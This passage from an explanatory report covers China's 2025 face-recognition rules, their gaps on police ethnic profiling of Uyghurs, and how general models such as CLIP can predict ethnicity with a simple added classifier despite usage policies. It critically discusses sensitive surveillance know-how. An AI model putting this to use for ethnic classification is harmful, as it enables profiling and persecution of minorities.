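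China's internet regulator and its Ministry of Public Security, which drafted the Uyghur standard in 2017, jointly issued rules on face recognition in March 2025. The rules took effect on 1 June. Companies must obtain consent or have another legal basis, offer an alternative to face scans, and register once they hold the facial data of 100,000 people. Cameras with face recognition in public places must be necessary for public security and carry a visible sign.

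These rules protect people from shops and landlords much better than from the police. The 2023 draft would have barred the use of face recognition to analyse a person's ethnicity or religion, except where national or public security required it, so even the draft would have left the Xuhui police free to continue. The final version omits this ban. The rules also define face recognition as identifying an individual, so software that attaches only an ethnic label may fall outside them. They exempt research and the training of algorithms.

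### General image-and-language models

The European ban applies to a use, whatever software performs it, which matters more as general models improve. Sony and colleagues found in 2025 that widely available models needed only a simple added classifier to predict ethnicity from faces. OpenAI had reported a similar ability in 2021 with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP averaged about 93% accuracy for racial classification on FairFace, a set of faces sorted into seven groups, according to its model card, a public summary of its abilities and limits.

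FairFace has no Uyghur category, so these results don't establish that CLIP could tell Uyghurs from Han. A police force could test this with labelled photographs, which it has, and a few hours of an engineer's time. This removes much of the "significant investment" that Healy described in 2021. The thousands of hours of labelling were necessary when a company trained a classifier largely from scratch, but a general model has already learned most of the facial features it needs.

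The makers of such models forbid this use. In the same document, OpenAI declared surveillance and face recognition "always out-of-scope" for CLIP. Its October 2025 usage policies ban inferring sensitive attributes from biometric data, and Anthropic's 2025 policy bans inferring race from such data. A company can enforce these terms on customers who send images to its servers, through measures such as refusing requests or closing accounts, but not on people who have downloaded a model. OpenAI released CLIP's code under a licence that allows almost any use, and many newer open models come with similar terms.

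Rules aimed at single papers do little to block this route. OpenAI's researchers presented CLIP at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021 as a way of learning from captions, and their paper discussed surveillance at length, so an ethics reviewer would have had little more disclosure to ask for. Rejecting the paper would not have withdrawn the model, because OpenAI had put it online months earlier.
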